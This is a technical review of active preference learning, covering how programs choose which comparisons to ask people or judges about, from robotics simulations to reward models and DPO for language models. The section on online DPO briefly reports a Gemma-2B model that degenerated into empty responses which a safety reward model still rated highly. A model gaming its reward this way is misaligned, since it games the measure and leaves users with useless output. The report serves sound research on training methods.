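A method's accuracy at predicting people's answers was a poor guide to the quality of its policy. In merging traffic, random questions gave the least accurate predictions after ten rounds (84%, against 86% to 89% for the other methods) but the best policy. In the kitchen, dropout with disagreement predicted 99% of the held-out answers correctly, more than any other method, but produced the worst policy. With only three runs, part of this mismatch may be due to chance.

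The number of questions already answered also affects whether active selection helps. In HalfCheetah, ensemble disagreement had its clearest lead when the program began with 50 random questions. The lead was smaller with 25, probably because the networks had not learned enough for their disagreements to be informative. It was also smaller with 100, probably because the program already had most of the information it needed. The choice of when to start active selection can therefore make it look better or worse in a study.

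### More dimensions

Wilde and colleagues found that maximum regret began to outperform information gain as the number of weights grew, presumably because more of the weights were irrelevant to the best behaviour. In a recent simulation, information gain performed poorly in high dimensions for a different reason.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) addresses devices such as exoskeletons, where a designer can choose the control settings but can't know beforehand how they will affect a particular person's effort or comfort. The program therefore learns two models at the same time. A forward model predicts the outcomes of each setting, and a reward model, here a Gaussian process, predicts how much the person likes those outcomes. For each question, the person tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

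They compared random questions, information gain (under its other name, mutual information) and a rule of their own called boundary lookahead. Their version of information gain takes the predicted outcomes of a setting as if they were certain and scores what the person's answer would reveal about the reward. Boundary lookahead asks how much trying a setting would help with other comparisons:

1. Draw 4,000 possible settings at random (more if there are over ten control parameters).
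2. Choose 32 targets. These are settings whose comparison with the last one tried looks informative and whose outcomes the program could predict better after more trials. They stand for the "preference boundary", the region where the program can't yet tell which setting the person prefers.
3. Make a shortlist of up to 24 settings to try. Most come from the top of the same ranking, and a few are random or have very uncertain outcomes.
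4. For each setting on the shortlist, imagine both possible answers and update the two models accordingly.
5. Ask about the setting that should leave the least still to learn about the 32 targets.

If U is the average information gain still available from comparing the targets with the last setting, the score is

score(setting) = U now − E[U after trying the setting]

A question scores well when its answer would settle many comparisons at once. Choosing a question this way takes 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.78 seconds for information gain, but the difference is negligible when each trial takes a person about two minutes.

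Park and Collins tested the rules on 30 simulated people with eight control parameters and eight outcomes. They counted the questions each rule needed before the program predicted 90% of held-out preferences correctly:

| Rule | Questions to reach 10% error | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

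These numbers depend heavily on which preferences the program has to predict. Rewards ran from 0 to 1, and the test gave equal weight to four groups of pairs, including pairs whose rewards differed by only 0.02 to 0.04. When Park and Collins kept only the pairs that differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead needed about 50 questions, or less than two hours. Information gain did worse than random questions on the easiest pairs, although it was well ahead on the whole test.

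As the number of dimensions grew, information gain lost its lead, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random selection. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage. The test measured how well each rule predicted preferences, which is close to what information gain is meant to improve, so the result can't be explained by information gain wasting questions on details irrelevant to behaviour. Park and Collins suggest that, in a large space with few answers, the plausible reward functions differ most in regions far from any data, where they are only extrapolating. Information gain selects questions from those regions, where the answers do little to improve predictions elsewhere.

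This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Park and Collins raised the number of control parameters together with the number of outcomes, so the forward model became harder to learn at the same time as the reward. Second, when a run had not reached 10% error after 1,000 questions, they extended its learning curve with a logarithmic formula, so the largest question counts are projections. In the 2024 comparison with CMA-ES, information gain still learned preferences with 32 features, but the program knew the features of every behaviour before asking. Having many dimensions seems to be a much bigger problem when the program must also predict what its questions will look like to the person.

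Comparing the policies gives somewhat different results. After 1,000 questions, Park and Collins had the program choose the best setting for each person. Information gain and boundary lookahead did about equally well when every setting was available. They then limited four of the eight control parameters to a low, middle or high range, in 210 different ways, as a new device or a safety rule might. When the program chose again without asking more questions, boundary lookahead came closest to the best available setting, a difference that a test using only the full set of settings would not have shown.

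### Noise

With more noise, every rule needed more questions, but both active rules gained a larger relative advantage over random selection. Park and Collins attribute this to the term in information gain that subtracts the person's unreliability, a term that boundary lookahead inherits.

In the four-trajectory example with the original rewards, comparing A with B yields 0.47 bits and comparing C with D yields 0.87. If all rewards are four times as large, the person hardly ever makes a mistake, both questions yield almost exactly 1 bit, and it makes little difference which one the program asks. If the rewards are a quarter of their original size, the person is often wrong and the yields fall to 0.04 and 0.16 bits, so the better question yields nearly four times as much information as the other.

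More noise therefore gives information gain more room to improve on random questions, but it also makes the rule more strongly favour questions that people can answer reliably. In this example that question is C–D, which has no bearing on which trajectory is best. A noisier simulation could widen information gain's lead over random questions on one measure while making its recommendations worse.

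Simulations can also add noise in several places. Park and Collins added small errors to the settings, larger ones to the measured outcomes, and a further error to the person's judgment of each reward. This last error made the person choose the wrong option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, but only 0.2% of the time when they differed by 0.08. If a simulation instead spread the same number of wrong answers evenly over all questions, a rule would gain less by choosing easy ones.

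### Which questions are available

A rule can only choose from the candidate pool, so the pool may partly determine which comparison is chosen. In the four-trajectory example, information gain and maximum regret select different comparisons only because C and D are available. If the pool contains only trajectories that are best under some reward, A–B is the only pair left and both rules select it.

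Maximum regret has two parts, the pool of best paths and the score, and a fair test has to separate them. In the driving tasks, changing the pool made no difference to information gain, so the score seems to explain the gap between the rules there, but in the building the pool clearly mattered.

The pools also differed in size. In the driving tasks, information gain had 500,000 pairs to choose from, while maximum regret had only 19,900 distinct ones. Wilde and colleagues report 40,000 for maximum regret, but that figure counts every pair twice and includes each path paired with itself. In the building, where each route had 5 to 32 paths, both rules had between 10 and 496 pairs. A random choice from 10 questions will often be close to the best one, so the scoring rule has little room to improve on it.

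Shin and colleagues ran into this limit when they collected answers from real people. Six participants each answered 100 randomly chosen comparisons about the medium maze, and each rule then picked 15 of those 100 to learn from. Ensemble disagreement scored an average of 117 and random questions 120, compared with 135 for the true reward. When all 600 answers were put in one pool, both rules scored about 123. Shin and colleagues conclude that active selection needs a larger pool. A pool of 100 contains on average only one question from the best 1%, and the program had to pick 15, which supports their conclusion. But this was also their first test with real people's answers, so the size of the pool may not be the whole explanation.

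Changing how the program generates its questions can help too. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents CRED, which varies both the trajectories and their environments. In tests with ten simulated people in each of two tasks, CRED's questions had higher information gain over the first ten rounds than those of the comparison methods, and CRED reached the true reward first, within 15 rounds. In the task that used street maps, the policies improved only slightly because the reward function's strong bias towards reaching the goal had made them about 90% accurate before the first question.

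### How the program represents what it doesn't know

All the rules score questions using the program's uncertainty, so a good rule can perform badly if that uncertainty is poorly estimated. Using too few samples is one possible cause. When Wilde and colleagues ran maximum regret in Driver, they drew 200 possible weight vectors once at the start. If the samples and the true weights all point in random directions, the closest of the 200 will typically have an alignment of about 0.97 with the true weights when there are four weights, but only about 0.58 when there are 19.

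A fixed sample also shrinks as answers rule out weight vectors. If each answer ruled out half of those remaining, 200 would last fewer than eight questions. Bıyık and colleagues' program instead draws new samples after each answer, so the samples become denser around the weights that are still plausible. This may be why information gain moved slightly ahead in the last two of the ten questions in Driver, though nobody has tested that explanation. Coarse samples do less harm when there are few possible behaviours, as in the building, because very different weights can still lead to the right route.

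The neural networks in an ensemble can agree by accident. If they all confidently predict the same answer to a question, both disagreement and information gain are near zero for that question, even when the networks are all wrong. A program that chooses questions by either measure is then unlikely to ask the one that would expose the mistake.

In Shin and colleagues' small maze, information gain scored 89 with an ensemble and 61 with dropout. That gap is bigger than the gap between information gain and disagreement under either method. In one hopping task, information gain led with three networks, disagreement with seven, and information gain again with 14. These changes in order are probably chance, because this was one of the tasks where a constant reward works as well as the true one.

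A reward model that can't express the person's preferences limits how well any rule can do. In Park and Collins's simulation, a linear reward model stopped improving before it reached 10% error, even with boundary lookahead choosing the questions, while the Gaussian process continued to improve. Leaving out outcomes the person cared about sharply increased the errors, but adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. When two rules end at the same level in a study, the first thing to check is whether the reward model could have improved any further.

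### People who answer as the learner expects

Most simulations create answers with the same formula that the program uses to interpret them, which favours information gain in particular.

The strongest evidence against this worry comes from Wilde and colleagues' experiments. Their simulated people followed the logistic model, which information gain assumed and maximum regret did not. Maximum regret still found better paths in two of the three tasks. If the mismatch had any effect, it should have made maximum regret look worse than it is.

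Some simulated people never make mistakes. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which uses information gain to learn which vibrations a person likes, the simulated person always picks the better option and reports a confidence from 1 to 5 in proportion to the difference between the two options. The learned ranking became steadily more accurate and then levelled off. This test is a sensible check that the method converges, but it can't show how well the rule works when people make errors.

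Park and Collins simulated people whose tastes had a different shape from the one the program assumed, generating their preferences from a rougher Gaussian process, simple polynomials and random neural networks. The mismatch did little harm. After 1,000 questions, the program predicted 6.4% to 7.7% of preferences wrongly, compared with 6.9% when the shapes matched. Park and Collins ran this test only with boundary lookahead, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch would change the ranking of the rules.

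In all of these simulations, the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. A person who can't judge a difference that the program treats as obvious would be a harder test. Suppose that C and D are long, confusing videos and the person in the four-trajectory example chooses between them at random. The program still assumes the person will answer correctly 98% of the time, so it asks about C and D first and treats the answer as reliable. If it later has to choose between C and D, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.07 points, when the true expected loss is 2.

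### One question at a time, or several

Nearly all the rules score a question without accounting for the ones that follow. Boundary lookahead accounts for them to a small extent by scoring a question on how much it would leave to learn afterwards. In Park and Collins's main test, it needed 150 fewer questions than information gain. But their version of information gain also ignored the uncertainty about outcomes, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from looking ahead.

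When a program chooses questions in batches, it can't use the answer to one question to choose the others in the same batch. If it takes the highest-scoring questions, it may ask almost the same thing several times. Suppose the pool in the four-trajectory example also contains close copies of C and D. The two questions with the highest information gain are then C–D and its copy, which together yield 0.96 bits, while C–D and A–B together yield 1.34 bits. A rule that performs badly in batches could therefore do well when questions are chosen one at a time, or with a batch method that selects varied questions.

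Shin and colleagues tested batches of 5, 10 and 20 questions per round in HalfCheetah. Ensemble disagreement beat random questions at all three sizes, but it scored 31, 42 and 33 respectively, so more questions did not reliably give a better policy. They had tuned the other settings for 10 questions per round, which may be why 10 scored best.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

No study appears to compare information gain, maximum regret and an upper-confidence bound in the same simulation. Lindner and colleagues came closest. In the Driver simulation, they tested information gain, maximum regret, random selection and their own method on the same pool, which contained all pairs of 200 policies that were each best under some reward. They also tested an older rule that picks the question expected to change the current policy most. They did not test an upper-confidence bound, and all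 the options came from the kind of pool that maximum regret requires.

A study of all three rules would need at least two pools, one of best paths and one that also includes ordinary behaviour. Maximum regret can't use the second pool, but information gain and the UCB rule should run on both to show how much of any difference comes from the pool. All the rules should use the same posterior, with enough samples that adding more doesn't change the questions, and the same procedure for turning the learned reward into a final recommendation. If the UCB rule uses β, the experimenters should tune it on people who aren't in the test.

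Experimenters should also test every rule on the same simulated people, as in Park and Collins's experiment, because some people's preferences are much harder to learn than others'. Comparing the rules person by person removes that variation, so results from 30 people show the difference between rules far more clearly than three separate runs do. They should repeat the test with simulated people whose answers don't follow the assumed model, and report alignment, regret in both the original and new scenes, and the reward lost during the questions.

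## The same rules in language-model training

In language-model training, the candidate pool is a set of responses to a prompt, and the answers to the comparisons train either a reward model or the language model itself.

The reward is often still a weighted sum of features, as in the robotics work, but the features come from a language model instead of a designer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers and a final layer takes their weighted sum. Fitting the weights to comparisons is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. Each list has 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, whereas the basic version of Driver has four features.

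To limit computation, most of the studies below freeze the language model and train only a small network, or an ensemble of them, on top of it. They also need thousands of answers, so another model usually gives them in place of a person. This may be a "judge", a large language model instructed to assess responses, or an existing reward model.

To measure success, researchers can train a reward model on the chosen comparisons and test how well it ranks new responses, or they can fine-tune a language model on the comparisons and test what it writes.

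### Training on comparisons directly

Standard RLHF fits a reward model first and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It begins with a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference, and defines an implicit reward for each response y:

r(y) = τ × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference, and τ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. (Many papers call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the β in upper-confidence bounds.) DPO puts the implicit reward into the logistic answer model and minimises

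loss = −log s(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where s is the logistic function. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and that probability is 50% for every pair. DPO therefore pushes equally hard whether the preferred response was slightly better or far better.

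### Nine ways to pick a pair

Melikidze and colleagues ran the largest comparison of selection rules for this kind of training. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and collected responses to each from 30 open-weight models. The models came from 12 families and had 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The program worked through the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, it scored all 30 responses with its ensemble, chose one pair and obtained a label. It retrained the ensemble after each batch. The frozen network under the ensemble was itself a trained reward model, so it already contained much of the information needed to predict people's preferences.

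The judge, a large open-weight model called Qwen 3 235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. To avoid ties, Melikidze and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for all five digits instead of its single most likely digit. The judge agreed with UltraFeedback's labels 76.7% of the time. Letting it reason before scoring lowered the figure to 73.5%, because it then usually put all its probability on one digit. On a separate benchmark it agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time, so its scores are a fairly rough substitute for human judgment.

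Melikidze and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They tested the DPO version on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how much a judge likes the responses. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2. Before training, the model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains, along with the judge's average scores for the responses in each dataset:

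| Rule | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
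| Best of four against another of the four | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.008 after DPO, or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, as significant. After DPO, the three existing bandit rules did significantly worse than random selection, while the two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, did much better. The order was different on RewardBench 2, which tests the reward model. InfoMax, which tied for last after DPO, scored 0.019 above random selection, just short of the threshold. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB scored about 0.05 below random selection.

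Some of these gains shrank when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds. After DPO, the average gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice that of random selection. On RewardBench 2, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. DeltaUCB's figure of 0.339 in the table is more than five standard deviations above the average of its repeats. They had tuned the active rules separately for DPO and for reward modelling, which may account for part of the difference. Overall, the repeats seem to support the new rules' advantage with DPO but not in training reward models.

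AlpacaEval 2 contributes a large share of the average because its scores moved much more than the others. Without it, the mean gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection, so the order stays the same. The new rules also needed fewer labels. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

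The method in the last row of the table pairs the responses of a large and a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is always better. It requires no labels, yet it gave the best result after DPO, ahead of every active rule. However, it produced by far the worst reward model, and it did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best with both.

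Changing the training method can matter about as much as changing the selection rule. On UltraFeedback's original pairs, the mean gain over five runs was 0.035 with DPO, 0.095 with SimPO and 0.106 with IPO. Random selection and double Thompson sampling also did much better with SimPO and IPO than with DPO, though only on large datasets.

These methods save labels but not computing time. Every prompt still needs 30 responses before the program can choose two, and the whole project used about 200,000 GPU hours. Smaller pools gave competitive results as long as the models in them were diverse, which suggests that a practical version could use much less computing time.

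### Why two strong responses make a weak training pair

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found the best responses, as intended, and their preferred responses scored 4.9 out of 5. But their rejected responses scored 4.6 and 4.7, so DPO was training the model to avoid text almost as good as the text it was supposed to imitate.

The four-trajectory example shows the problem in numbers. Treat A, B, C and D as four responses to a prompt, and suppose both coins fell heads, so that they are worth 5, 3, 2 and −2. Suppose also that the language model writes each of them a quarter of the time, and that training can change each probability separately. A small DPO step on a correctly labelled pair then raises the model's expected reward in proportion to

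r(preferred) − r(rejected)

A step on A–D is worth 7 units and a step on A–B only 2. Both steps make A more likely, but the step on A–B also makes B, the second-best response, less likely.

This remains true even if the program already has the results of both coin flips. Every question then has an information gain of zero, because no answer would change the program's estimate of the reward. But the language model hasn't learned that reward yet, and A–D is still the most useful pair to train it on. In the robotics experiments, a comparison only had to inform the reward function, because a planner turned the learned reward into behaviour. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the comparison.

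Labelling errors make close pairs even less useful, because a judge is more likely to pick the worse response when the two are nearly equal. Training on that label then moves the model in the wrong direction. Melikidze and colleagues also make this argument, describing large quality gaps as a less noisy signal. The preference for large gaps comes from an earlier claim, the "delta learning hypothesis", that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is.

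InfoMax failed for another reason. Small, old models are erratic, so the ensemble's uncertainty was highest for their responses, and InfoMax kept choosing them. The preferred responses in its pairs scored only 3.7 on average, just half a point more than the rejected ones. Such pairs are poor examples to imitate, but they cover parts of the quality range where the reward is hard to predict, which may be why they trained a reward model at least as well as random pairs did.

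Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses gave the widest gap, 3.3 points, but a smaller gain after DPO than DRTS, which had a gap of 2.8. The new rules choose with some uncertainty, which makes their pairs more varied, and that variety may help.

None of the language-model studies discussed here tested maximum regret. The main practical obstacle to using it is that it needs a planner. With a fixed pool of 30 responses, it wouldn't need one, because scoring all 30 would find the best response under a given reward function. But the rule compares two responses, each of which is best under some plausible reward function, so it would probably choose two strong ones, as double Thompson sampling did. It might identify the best response quickly and still produce poor data for DPO.

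### When all the responses come from one model

A second study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, the program selected some pairs, a judge labelled them, and DPO updated the model.

They compared random pairs with one active rule, which has two steps:

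1. Keep the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the model is least sure what to write.
2. Among those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

The main experiments used three models with between 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and a further test used one with 7 billion. Oh and colleagues trained them to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, with 10,000 examples for each goal. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to members of the GPT-5 family. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model to the model before DPO. To check for side effects, they also measured the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks.

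On harmlessness they ran 12 combinations of judge and model, each with three random seeds. The active rule had the higher average win rate in six, and random selection in the other six. These are five of the 12:

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 | 0.785 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
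| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 0.685 | 0.651 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.35 | −0.39 |

With GPT-5-mini, the strongest judge in this set, random selection beat the active rule all three times, but the active rule preserved slightly more of the models' general ability.

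The active rule's benefit is clearest in the last two rows. With random pairs and a weaker judge, some runs of Gemma-2B collapsed, losing much of the model's general ability. The active rule avoided this. The standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, larger than the average losses, so the damage came from only some seeds. Llama-3.2-3B had a similar problem with DeBERTa as the judge, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with active ones.

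The win rates in these rows deserve little trust. In one run of Gemma-2B with Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, responses initially averaged 206 characters. After 500 steps, all 16 test responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 0.70. An empty response can't contain anything harmful, which may be why Beaver scored these well.

The active rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with a full cycle of writing responses, selecting pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time could be worthwhile if expert labels were expensive and the rule needed far fewer of them, but it showed no such reduction here. Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so much larger models might behave differently.

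### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results overlap more than their headline findings suggest. Melikidze and colleagues also found that several established active rules lose to random selection, but that two rules built to find large gaps in quality beat it by a wide margin. It is unclear why the active rule in the other study, which also looks for large differences, didn't do the same.

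One likely reason is the difference between the response pools. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, so a rule can find pairs with large gaps in quality. Several responses from one model are usually much closer in quality, so there are few large gaps for any rule to find. Oh and colleagues offer the related explanation that responses from the current model may already be so relevant to its training that it learns something from any pair of them.

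The two studies also measure the gap differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB use an ensemble that predicts the judge's preferences, whereas the rule in online DPO uses the implicit reward of the model being trained. This reward is zero for every response at the first step, so the rule can't distinguish between pairs. Later, a large difference means that training has already made the model favour one response over the other. If the judge agrees with the model and the difference is 4, the gradient is proportional to 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model hasn't learned to rank. A pair with a large difference produces a large gradient only if the judge disagrees with the model.

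So the studies don't contradict each other, but they differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Running DRTS on responses from a single model, with a separately trained ensemble, would show whether the response pool or the selection rule explains the different results. If DRTS also failed in that test, its success would seem to depend on weak models supplying the rejected responses.

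### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

A team that only wants an accurate reward model doesn't need pairs that are good examples to imitate, so it has a stronger reason to ask informative questions. Even rules that resemble double Thompson sampling may work here, although double Thompson sampling itself did badly on RewardBench 2.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reduces computation by applying the Laplace approximation only to the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 weights. The method chooses one response by Thompson sampling, then chooses a second to compare with it based on how strong the second response seems and how uncertain the result would be. A parameter α sets the balance between the two, from 0 (uncertainty alone) to 1 (strength alone).

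One test of this used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model supplying the labels. After 1,400 comparisons, across three runs, the new reward models predicted between 57.7% and 59.7% of held-out labels correctly, depending on α, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. The best settings were practically tied, so this test gives little evidence about the right mixture. After 3,500 comparisons, the range was 58.7% to 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

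The larger experiment was run only once, and random selection scored lower than it had with fewer comparisons, which suggests that chance affects the scores considerably. All the scores are also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cercola and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy, so it isn't known whether the improvement would carry over to a fine-tuned language model.

**D-optimal design.** Statisticians faced a similar choice long before language models, when they had to decide which experiments to run. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply their methods to the last layer of a reward model. If x is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the information about the weights from a set of comparisons is the matrix

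I = Σ p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of this matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. This criterion is closely related to information gain, because the entropy of a Gaussian posterior depends on the same determinant. A "past-aware" version also includes the comparisons already collected, to avoid collecting the same information twice.

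The two parts of the formula conflict. The part with x is larger when the responses are very different, while p(1 − p) is larger when the result is hard to predict. For pairs that differ only in how far apart they are along one direction, the information is proportional to u² × p(1 − p), where u is the difference in reward. It peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At a difference of 6 the information is a fifth of its peak, and at zero there is none. This is why Shen and colleagues recommend moderate differences in reward. They compare an extreme pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about either player.

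Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. A stronger reward model supplied the labels. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and selected 125 to 1,000 of those pairs. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 new responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and how good the response it ranked highest was.

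Over five runs, the two D-optimal rules needed fewer labels than the others, and their results varied less between runs. They beat a rule that always picks the largest predicted difference in reward, which is similar to the selection that worked so well with DPO. They also beat BatchBALD, which computes information gain for a whole batch of questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that a full Bayesian treatment of the network relies on more assumptions that could be wrong, whereas the D-optimal rules model uncertainty only in the last layer.

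The D-optimal rules learned faster in small batches, and retraining the reward model took only a few minutes, so frequent updates are practical. Most methods also learned faster when the program could compare responses to different prompts, and the rule that picks the comparison with the least predictable answer improved most. Such comparisons are easy for a reward model, which can score any prompt and response, but they seem stranger to ask of a person.

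**Near-ties.** Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design spends labels on pairs whose ranking is already clear. Their goal is to predict the better response in every pair of a fixed pool. Suppose the program estimates that one response is better by 3 points, give or take 2. That estimate is imprecise, but the first response almost certainly wins. A second pair has an estimated difference of 0.3, give or take 0.5, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun score each pair by

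score = width of uncertainty − |estimated difference|

The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.2, so the program chooses the second as its next query. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the first.

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are d pairs, and a label for one reveals nothing about the others. All but one have a difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A rule based on uncertainty alone keeps selecting all the pairs until the ranking of the hardest is clear, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule drops each easy pair once its ranking is clear, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 pairs with ε = 0.1 would need 200 labels instead of 10,000. In real data the pairs share features, so a label for one also helps rank others, and the saving should be smaller.

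Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's data with the original human labels, while the other studies used labels from models. They trained a linear reward on the frozen features of a 2-billion-parameter model, chose comparisons in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off, while asking only about the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later.

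Each reward model also picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule beat every alternative on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in the experiment included zero.

DeltaUCB and DRTS avoid near-ties. These pairs add little to DPO training, although anyone who wants to rank every pair must eventually settle them. Most developers who build a reward model want to train a language model with it, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate ranking would improve the language model.

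## When the type of question matters more than the rule

An acquisition rule can choose only among the questions a program can ask. The type of question determines which answers a person can give, which limits how much the program can learn from each one. In most of the studies so far, the question was which of two options is better. A person could also mark on a slider how much better one option is, rank several options at once, or say which feature decided their choice.

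### What one answer can hold

An answer can't carry more information than its entropy. With n permitted answers, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at log₂ n bits. The table includes a rating from 1 to 10, a type that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses alongside comparisons.

| Type of question | Permitted answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict choice between two | 2 | 1.00 |
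| Soft choice (with "about equal") | 3 | 1.58 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2.00 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Strict choice, plus the one of seven features that mattered most | 14 | 3.81 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.39 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 |

Real answers give much less information than these ceilings allow. Some answers are more likely than others, which lowers the entropy, and the formula for information gain subtracts the uncertainty caused by people's inconsistency. In the four-trajectory example, a soft choice has a ceiling 0.58 bits higher than a strict one, but it raises the information from comparing A with B only from 0.47 to 0.52 bits. Asking about C and D instead adds 0.40 bits with the same type of question.

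Noise takes the most from the types with the highest ceilings. Suppose a person has a position in mind that is equally likely to be anywhere on a slider from −1 to 1, and then misses it by a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation is 0.1, neighbouring positions on a 21-position slider are hard to tell apart. If it is 0.35, so are positions several steps apart. The approximate information in one answer is then:

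| Type | No noise | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft choice | up to 1.58 bits | 1.24 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Slider with 21 positions | up to 4.39 bits | 2.35 bits | 0.92 bits |

The slider keeps an advantage, but at the higher noise level it is worth only about a third more than a soft choice.

Some types of question also limit what a program could learn, however many answers it gets. If a perfect demonstrator chose among the four trajectories, they would always show A or B, so the program would never learn whether C is better than D. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparisons between any two trajectories leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward weights than demonstrations do, because a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting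 point. The proof concerns what each type could reveal with unlimited answers, so a single demonstration can still teach the program as much as many comparisons.

### What a slider answer rules out

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık, Sadigh and Smith model a slider answer as a measurement of the difference in reward. If the person makes no errors, the position for trajectories P and Q is

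ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α × δ)

with anything beyond 1 or −1 moved to the end of the slider. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person uses the ends. Someone with α = 0.5 pushes the slider all the way once the difference reaches half of the maximum.

A slider answer limits the possible weights more than a choice does. A choice made without errors shows only which side of a flat surface (a hyperplane) the weight vector lies on, so it halves the remaining space at best. A slider answer between the two ends also gives the size of the difference. If the scale α × δ is known, this turns the inequality into an equation, so the weight vector must lie *on* a hyperplane instead of to one side of it. An answer at either end shows only that the difference is at least α × δ, which is still a tighter limit than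 a choice gives.

In practice the scale α is unknown, so the program learns it together with the weights. Two slider answers give the ratio of two reward differences, whatever the scale. With ten features, ten suitably varied answers would determine the weights up to their overall length. Ten choices would still leave about a thousandth of the original space, even if each one halved what remained.

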